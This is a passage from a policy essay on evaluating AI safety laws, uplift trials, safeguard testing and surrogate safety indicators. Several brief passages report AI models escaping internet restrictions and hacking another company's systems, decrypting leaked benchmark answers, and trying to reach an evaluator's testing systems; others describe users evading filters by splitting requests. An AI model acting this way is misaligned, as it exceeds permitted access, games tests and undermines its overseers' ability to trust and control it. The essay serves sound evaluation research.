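The audits that employers post are probably more favourable than the ones they withhold. Audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

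Even after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found only 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city kept no public repository, and some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. Two audits that both satisfy the law may also not be comparable, because the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

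Official enforcement records were also a poor guide to compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. A low count of violations or complaints under such a system is almost no evidence of how employers behave.

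Lawmakers could avoid much of this in the outside-testing law by tying coverage to facts outsiders can verify. They could also require every developer near the threshold to file a signed statement of whether the law covers it and why. The statements from firms that claim exemption would give evaluators the denominator that New York lacks.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of what the public knows about compliance comes from documents whose content developers chose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, though the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. The timing suggests that the deadlines affected what the companies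 wrote, but it is not enough to separate the effect of SB 53 from that of the European rules. All five companies already had frameworks.

Other duties produce fewer public records. Large developers must send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A researcher with only public documents cannot tell whether these assessments arrive on time or whether a company changes anything after writing one.

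*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 also did not cover this hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer can therefore have no recorded violations of the law in a year when its models break into another company. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An open investigation is not evidence that OpenAI breached SB 53 or any other law.

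Two further things make the first year hard to evaluate. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). If developers in California behave differently in 2027, SB 53 will be only one possible reason. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed basic choices for the state to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Until California makes these choices, two coders could judge the same developer differently without either being wrong.

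### What happens after testers find a flaw

A developer can comply with a duty to allow testing and then ignore the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for company responses to outside testing. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse safety findings, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks.

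For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk (86 per cent), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

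The 86 per cent is a measure of public documentation, so it cannot show that companies did nothing. A company that fixes a flaw quietly, or announces the fix without crediting the testers, falls into the same category as a company that leaves the flaw alone. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, because details of a fix can help attackers, and crediting a tester may mean admitting that the company's own staff missed something. Suppose that developers silently fixed a share u of the 154 flaws, and that all 25 documented responses worked. The share of significant flaws that developers fixed would then be

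0.14 + 0.86u

which is 14 per cent if they silently fixed none, 57 per cent if they fixed half, and 100 per cent if they fixed them all. Public documents cannot narrow this range.

The 25 documented responses are also uncertain. A company may credit a tester for a fix it had already planned, and announcing a fix does not show that it still works when someone rewords the request.

Published findings may also differ from those developers receive in private. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it and what becomes public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers release with new models, and found that 68 per cent of the evaluations were internal. Testers who work closely with a developer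 may get more flaws fixed but publish fewer of them. The response rate across all findings would then be higher than the rate for published findings.

The Belfer Center study shows that, for most significant findings, nobody outside the company can verify a response. It recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

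### A register with fixed retests

A confidential register of findings would let evaluators retest the model instead of searching for company statements. An office independent of developers and testers would run the register and collect four things about each flaw.

| Entry | When | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's sealed list of flaws it already knows about | Before outside testing starts | Whether the testers found anything new |
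| The exact test, the model version and a severity rating | The day the testers report the flaw | What a fix would have to change |
| The developer's answer: fixed, planned, disputed or declined | Within 30 days | Whether public silence hides a response |
| Results of repeat tests | 30, 90 and 365 days after the report | Whether a fix works and lasts |

The sealed list helps test the finding link, because without it a developer could claim afterward that it already knew about every flaw, and nobody could prove otherwise. Developers might pad their lists with every weakness they can imagine, so each item should come with a working demonstration.

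The repeat tests check whether developers have fixed the reported flaws. A different tester should run them with new requests of similar difficulty, because a developer could otherwise pass by blocking the exact wording in the original report. The test dates should be set in advance so that nobody can choose a convenient time. If the developer has replaced the model by then, the tester should test for the flaw in the new model and record the replacement separately.

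Some flaws disappear without outside pressure because models change. The sealed list will contain flaws that the developer knew about but outside testers never reported, and repeat tests on those show how quickly the developer fixes flaws by itself. Comparing these with reported flaws is imperfect because outside testers may report the more serious ones, but comparing flaws with the same severity rating removes part of the difference.

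The register must be confidential because it would contain working attacks. The office could still publish totals for each developer, such as 22 of 40 serious flaws fixed within 90 days. It should also record who found each flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluators who work for the developer, those under contract to it, and independent ones. If contracted testers report fewer serious flaws than independent testers do on the same model, the evaluator learns something about how well flaws are being found.

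### Tracing why a fix happened

Repeat tests show that a flaw has gone, but an evaluator needs internal records and interviews to learn why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices. METR conducted the first such assessment in March 2026. Evaluators could use the same access to find out what prompted a sample of fixes.

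It helps to write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. If the outside report caused the fix, the engineers' first task record for the fix should date from after the report and refer to it, and staff should have moved from other work. If the developer had already planned the fix, earlier release plans should mention it. A complaint from a journalist or customer in the same week could also have prompted the fix. The evaluator should interview engineers and managers separately, before showing them any records, because people who have seen the dates tend to remember events in a way that fits those dates.

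This method works best for a few dozen important fixes. Staff may give outsiders too much credit to please a regulator, or too little to protect their own reputation. The evaluator should therefore choose which fixes to trace, preferably at random, and also trace some flaws that nobody fixed, which can show whether the reports reached anyone with the authority to act.

### Choosing at random which findings get follow-up

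The office could also use the register to run a randomised trial. Developers would receive every finding immediately. The most dangerous findings would stay out of the trial and all get formal follow-up, which might mean a written demand for a plan, a named official who checks progress, and a meeting if the deadline passes. The office would choose half of the remaining findings at random for the same follow-up. Testers would repeat the test for every finding, without knowing which findings had received follow-up.

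Suppose the trial includes 180 findings, about as many as Casper and colleagues counted as significant over three and a half years. If, within 90 days, developers fix 60 per cent of the 90 flaws with follow-up and 40 per cent of the others, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34. A trial of this size would probably miss a true effect of 10 points. The office should draw lots separately for each developer, so that the flaws of one unusually diligent company cannot end up mostly in one group.

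Two kinds of spillover can distort the result. One fix may remove several related flaws, which makes the groups look too similar, so the office should bundle related findings and assign each bundle to a single group. Developers may also move engineers from flaws without follow-up to flaws with it. The trial would then show a large effect even if the total number of fixes had not changed. To detect this, the office could vary the share of findings that get follow-up, say 25 per cent in some quarters and 75 per cent in others, and check whether total fixes rise with that share.

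The trial would estimate what formal follow-up adds for developers who already know that someone will retest the flaw. It would not estimate the full effect of the outside-testing law, which also includes finding flaws that nobody would have found without it. To estimate the full effect, an evaluator would have to combine the trial's results with the sealed lists and an estimate of how much testing developers would have allowed voluntarily.

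## Testing whether a safeguard makes the harmful act harder

Testing whether a safeguard makes a harmful act harder takes an experiment in which people attempt a difficult task with different kinds of help. Repeat tests can show only that a model no longer gives the dangerous answer a tester reported. Someone who wanted that answer may still succeed at the task by rewording the request or finding the missing step on a website, or may never have needed the answer.

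Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. They usually measure it with a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the help they receive.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

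The researchers first choose participants who resemble the people the policy targets. Nobody can recruit would-be attackers, so Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques.

The participants then need a harmless task that draws on the same skills as the harmful one. In this trial they worked on five tasks, such as keeping cells alive and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

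An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The groups worked in separate spaces on laptops that the study supplied, and filters blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Everyone had taken the same four-hour course on using AI before the assignment.

Staff should be able to measure the main outcome without knowing which group a participant was in. In this study, that outcome was completing all three core tasks, and staff tested samples in mixed batches under code names. Participants knew whether they had AI, so their expectations could account for part of any difference between the groups.

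Researchers preregister a trial by filing its design and main outcome with an outside registry, to stop themselves from picking a flattering outcome after seeing the data. Hong and colleagues did this before their trial started, and they filed the analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but they did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

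The main analysis compares everyone in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, including people who gave up. In this trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. Among the rest, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63 per cent of the internet group. With everyone included, the figures were 69 and 55 per cent, and the gap fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The gap may be larger when dropouts are excluded partly because of which people stayed in each group.

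### What nine completions can show

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

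The result is this imprecise because the work was much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, though the models may still have made some difference.

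*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, argues that trials should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do rather than a yes-or-no answer. In the pilot, for example, the AI confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment. Most volunteers without AI managed most of the protocol, which left AI little room to help. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, with a task that almost nobody finished. Description is a good way to find a task of suitable difficulty and to explain a result afterwards, but it can't show how many fewer people succeed because of a safeguard, which is the number needed for the hindering link.

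### Why a computer-based trial found a much larger effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and they did better with AI on seven of eight sets of problems. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

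The tasks probably explain the difference between the two trials better than the models do, since the models came from roughly the same period. A model can supply the whole answer to a question, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, a person had to do the work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice of material can waste days of work, while a wrong answer loses one question. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

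The computer-based trial also had a looser design. Ten of its participants switched between having AI and not having it in a fixed order, without random assignment, and most of those who worked on the written problems were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. These weaknesses make the exact size of the threefold gain less certain, though they probably don't account for it.

Both results can be right, since AI may help novices a great deal with knowing what to do and much less with doing it. An attack with an engineered virus requires both, so the larger figure does not measure how much AI raises the chance of an attack.

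### Measuring the safeguard as well as the danger

Neither trial tested a safeguard. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters developers use to catch dangerous requests and answers. Their trial measured how much help a safeguard would have to remove. Even a very large effect would not have shown whether any safeguard removes that help.

Participants in the computer-based trial faced safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, which goes further than their evidence. Participants may have had difficulties they did not mention, and a model with good safeguards might reasonably answer many of the test questions. More importantly, nobody in the trial used the same models without safeguards, so the trial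 cannot show how much better participants would have done without them.

An evaluator can separate the danger a model poses from the effect of its safeguards by running a trial with three groups: people without AI, people using an AI model with safeguards, and people using the same model without them. Suppose that 3, 5 and 10 per cent of these groups, respectively, complete a harmless task that stands in for the harmful one. The model without safeguards then raises the completion rate by 7 percentage points, and the safeguards reduce that increase to 2 points.

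| Comparison | Question it answers | Difference in the example | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without safeguards against no AI | How much danger does the model itself add? | 7 points | About 190 |
| AI without safeguards against AI with safeguards | How much do the safeguards hinder people? | 5 points | About 430 |
| AI with safeguards against no AI | How much added danger remains? | 2 points | About 1,500 |

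The safeguards in this example remove 5 of the 7 points that AI adds, or 71 per cent. A trial without the unprotected model would show only that the safeguarded model adds 2 points, which could mean that the safeguards work well or that the model would have helped little even without them. If the trial instead left out the people without AI, it would show the fall from 10 to 5 per cent, but not that 3 of the remaining 5 points would have occurred anyway.

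All three groups keep internet access, so the results already include people who are refused by the AI and finish the task with a textbook. When assessing the harm link, the evaluator needs to count only switching to other AI models and to helpers that the trial ruled out. Counting textbooks again would make the safeguard look less effective than it is.

A study of the outside-testing law needs one more group, which uses the version of the model that the developer would have released without the law. If the completion rate is 10 per cent with no safeguards, 6 per cent with that version and 5 per cent after the fixes that the law prompted, the law lowered the rate by 1 percentage point. The other 4 points come from safeguards the developer would have included anyway.

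*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how easily evaluators can credit the wrong safeguard when a system has several. The study placed extra filters behind commercial AI models and checked whether each combination intervened more often on risky biology questions than on matched harmless ones. Two of six combinations passed a test that Mahato had set in advance. In both, the model provider's refusals produced all of the benefit, a gap of 55 percentage points between risky and harmless questions. The extra filters reduced that gap by 4.3 points in one combination and did not change it in the other.

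### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group to detect a change from a completion rate of p₁ to p₂ is roughly

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here a is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect where there is none, which is the significance level. The value of b is 0.84 if they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which is the trial's power. For a safeguard that lowers completion from 10 to 5 per cent, the calculation is

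7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

Three groups of this size require about 1,300 people, but most existing trials are much smaller. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The median trial had 110 people, although three had more than 1,000. With 77 people per group, as in the laboratory trial, researchers would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

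The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its researchers (METR, 2026). At the same cost per person, a trial with 1,300 people would cost about $16 million. The actual cost should be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but few laboratories could hold that many novices.

A study can use fewer participants if it measures an outcome that more people reach. If 60 per cent of people without safeguards and 45 per cent of people with them reach some intermediate step, about 170 per group are enough. But a safeguard may delay people at that step without stopping them from finishing. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at almost every intermediate step but did not finish more often than the other group.

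The right error rates depend on which mistake would be worse. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect is worse, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95 per cent power. In a test of whether a safeguard works, it is worse to conclude that an ineffective safeguard works, which calls for a stricter significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the level at 0.5 per cent for novel causal claims. In the running example, 95 per cent power raises the required sample to about 715 people per group, the stricter significance level raises it to about 730, and both together raise it to about 1,090.

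Developers may also want to claim that a model with safeguards adds no meaningful danger. A statistically insignificant difference does not support this claim, because a small trial will rarely find a significant one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers decide beforehand how much added danger would be tolerable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points, and a trial with 430 people per group finds completion rates of 5 per cent with the protected model and 3 per cent without AI. The 2-point difference is not significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 points. The trial therefore doesn't establish safety, because an increase above the limit remains possible.

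### Published comparisons of models with and without safeguards

The closest published comparison concerns persuasion, where researchers can recruit participants cheaply and measure the effect on them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. When told to argue for the theory, a version with almost all of its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, raised belief by 11.9 points and tried to persuade people just as often.

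The versions differed by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.9. The standard safeguards may therefore not have reduced this harm at all, and probably reduced it by less than 30 per cent. When the researchers instructed the standard model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by just 4.6 points. This shows that a safeguard can reduce the effect, although someone misusing the model could leave out that instruction if they controlled the instructions. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, so results for one company's safeguards may not hold for its next model.

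Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each version rather than assigning them at random, so differences between the samples could partly explain why results did or did not differ between versions. The study also had no group without AI, though earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a model about something unrelated.

For weapons, the nearest equivalent is a before-and-after test at Amazon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected attack plans from 527 novices covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some novices had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without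 knowing which ones were written or revised with the model. An improvement counted as uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

Amazon then trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content filter. A follow-up test with the same criteria found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is more than most developers have published, but the main paper doesn't report how far the scores fell. A very small change can bring a score below a threshold. A score can also drop by chance, because Amazon had singled out the radiological results for being high, and unusually high results tend to be lower when measured again. Assigning some people in the follow-up to the old version of the model and others to the new one would have avoided both problems.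 Since nobody carried out the plans, the study also can't show whether better plans would have led to more success.

A trial should also measure how much a safeguard hinders ordinary users, because a filter that blocks everything would look perfect in the comparisons described so far. Mahato allowed interventions on at most 20 per cent of harmless questions. For the two combinations that had passed the earlier test, the data from a new set of questions could not rule out intervention rates as high as 52 and 41 per cent. Giving some participants in each group a legitimate research task would show how much the safeguard hinders scientists, measured in the same units as its benefit.

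### When the safeguard does not recognise the stand-in task

Safeguards screen for dangerous requests, so questions about a harmless virus may never trigger a filter that works perfectly. A trial that uses such a virus would then find no difference between the protected and unprotected models, even if the filter would have stopped a real attacker.

A developer could solve this by building a research copy of the filter that treats the stand-in subject as forbidden. Before the trial, the researchers should check that the copy catches about the same share of forbidden requests as the real filter does on its own subject, and blocks about the same share of innocent ones, so that the results apply to the real filter.

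The stand-in task also needs checking. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting one only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, explaining more than 25 per cent of the variation. That is a low bar, since nearly three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The check also can't include the dangerous task itself.

### Other ways a trial can mislead

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* groups its 33 guidelines under five principles. The principles cover whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the treatment caused the difference, who the result applies to, whether the statistics support the claim, and whether other people can check the work. Each raises difficulties in AI trials that are rare in drug trials.

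Participants assigned to the internet-only group of an AI trial can still open a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so even this group may receive some help from it. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend restricted laptops, separate schedules for the groups, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay.

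The most damaging breach in a safeguard trial is when people assigned the protected model secretly use an unprotected one. If a fifth of them do this and succeed as often as the unprotected group, the protected group's completion rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, and the researchers would need about 720 people per group instead of 430. A trial that allows switching also can't show whether the safeguard failed or people avoided it. Real misusers can switch models too, but that question belongs under the harm link.

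Developers can also change a model or its filters during a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests, although its name had not changed. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to METR, and the AI group received some of them partway through. If a filter changes halfway through a trial of safeguards, the early and late results come from different safeguards. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the model version, which requires the developer of a commercial model to keep a frozen copy available. If an update is unavoidable, every group should receive it on the same day.

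Volunteers also differ from attackers in motivation and skill. A student on hourly pay may give up after two refusals that wouldn't stop someone who has planned an attack for a year, so a trial can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Paying volunteers a large bonus for success narrows the gap in motivation. Skill with AI also matters. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Researchers can recruit some people experienced with AI and report their results separately. They still can't learn much about trained biologists from a trial of novices, because biologists may be able to use a model's help in ways that novices can't, but METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run.

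Attackers learn from one another, but participants in a trial usually face a safeguard alone and for the first time. Researchers could therefore have professional testers try to defeat the safeguard for several weeks before the trial, under strict security, and then give half of the protected group whatever help the testers have developed. Results from the other half would measure how well the safeguard works against beginners on their first attempt. If 5 per cent of participants complete the task without the testers' help and 9 per cent complete it with that help, most of the protection would disappear once a working method spread.

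Even a well-run trial goes out of date. In the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models that the novices had used. The weak effect in the laboratory trial therefore doesn't show how much today's models, without safeguards, would help a novice. A safeguard can also become more effective after it is tested, as developers improve their filters, or less effective, as attackers improve their methods.

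Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too short for a trial like this. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to calibrate the quick automated tests that developers run on every model. A company might then release a model and learn months later that its safeguards are too weak. That may be tolerable if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. It can't do that once people have downloaded a model's weights, so a model with downloadable weights has to go through the trial before release.

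## Checking whether an indicator can stand in for the harm

Trials with human participants take months, so developers and regulators mostly judge safety by quicker measures such as test scores, refusal rates and incident counts. A measure like this is a surrogate for the harm only if evidence shows that it predicts how a safety mechanism changes the harm. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, partly because of a trial in which a plausible indicator badly misled doctors.

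### Heart drugs that improved the indicator and raised deaths

Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, assuming this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. Its researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

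Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5 per cent). The extra heartbeats were a real warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs probably also triggered fatal heart rhythms, an effect the indicator did not measure.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the trial stopped using those two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate: an indicator for which a valid test of whether a treatment affects the indicator is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Let Z record whether a mechanism is in place, S the indicator and Y the harm. Statisticians usually turn Prentice's definition into four conditions:

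1. The mechanism changes the indicator: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The mechanism changes the harm: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y).
3. The indicator predicts the harm: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. For any given value of the indicator, the harm is the same with and without the mechanism: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because the mechanism's whole effect on the harm has to pass through the indicator. The heart drugs did not meet it. It is also hard to confirm, since a small study may miss a difference that exists. Because of the second condition, nobody can validate a surrogate without measuring the harm itself at least once.

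### A safety score that improves while harm rises

An invented example shows how an AI indicator can fail in the same way. A developer replaces a filter that reads whole conversations with one that reads single messages. The developer's safety test consists of single dangerous messages. Of 1,000 people who try to misuse the model, 800 ask in one message and 200 split the task into many harmless-looking ones. The second group is more skilled. With the model's help, 10 per cent of them complete the harmful task, compared with 1 per cent of the first group. Nobody completes it without help.

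| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message requests stopped (the safety score) | 80% | 95% |
| Split-up requests stopped | 70% | 20% |
| People who get help | 220 | 200 |
| People who complete the task | 7.6 | 16.4 |

The safety score rises by 15 points and fewer people get help, yet completed misuse more than doubles. With either filter, the people who are stopped do less harm than those who get through, so the third condition holds. The fourth condition fails because 3.5 per cent of the people who get past the old filter complete the task, compared with 8.2 per cent of those who get past the new one.

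This is why a correlation between indicator and harm is not enough. An evaluator needs to know whether changing the indicator changes the harm, and has to check this for several interventions. For each intervention i, let aᵢ be its effect on the indicator and bᵢ its effect on the harm. The evaluator then fits

bᵢ = c + d × aᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the part of the effect on harm that the indicator fails to predict. A good surrogate has small errors and a value of c near zero, so that an intervention that leaves the indicator alone also leaves the harm alone. A single intervention can't establish this, because a line can always pass through one point. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed this approach for medical trials in 2000. Even a strong result applies only to interventions like the ones in the study. A score that works for ten filters on single messages may fail for an eleventh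 filter that works differently.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks described as safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability score, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

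| Benchmark | What a higher score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting around refusals | −0.31 |
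| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report progress on ethics and truthfulness while also giving the model more knowledge that is useful for weapons.

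The scoring formula alone can determine whether an indicator closely tracks a model's accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

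These correlations describe only models from 2024 or earlier, and they can't show whether a benchmark predicts harm. A benchmark may predict some accidents even if it tracks capability, and being unrelated to capability doesn't guarantee that it predicts anything. The study does give evaluators an easy first check. If a safety score rises with every larger model, a rise in it is weak evidence that a new safeguard is working.

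Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, and models can find their own shortcuts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a web-search benchmark leaked online through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The UK AI Security Institute built a monitor to catch such cheating and treats its counts as a lower bound, because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one badly configured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

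### Company ratings and counts of frameworks

Ratings such as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's grades mostly track what companies disclose and promise, so a company can improve its grade by writing more. To validate a rating, researchers would have to show that companies whose grades rise go on to have fewer harmful events per use than they otherwise would have had. There are too few companies to show this by simply comparing grades with incident rates. With 12 companies, even a correlation of −0.5 could easily be due to chance. A real correlation might also only mean that careful companies both write better documents and have fewer incidents.

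Two ratings can agree without either being a good guide to severe harm. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used an AI judge to look for misbehaviour in models' replies to ordinary public chats. The resulting ranking of 11 models almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a correlation of 0.97). This could mean that ordinary chats reveal high-stakes dangers. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts, in which case both rankings would be poor guides to severe harm.

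The number of published safety frameworks is an even weaker indicator. It counts documents, so a vague framework adds as much as a strict one. Once every frontier developer has a framework, the number can no longer rise, however much safety changes. It also provides only one figure a year for the whole industry, which is too little data to separate the effect of frameworks from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

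### Refusal rates and the forecasts made from them

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. A developer can raise it by blocking the wording of known test questions, or by making the model refuse harmless requests as well. The rate is useful only if it predicts how the model behaves once people are using it.

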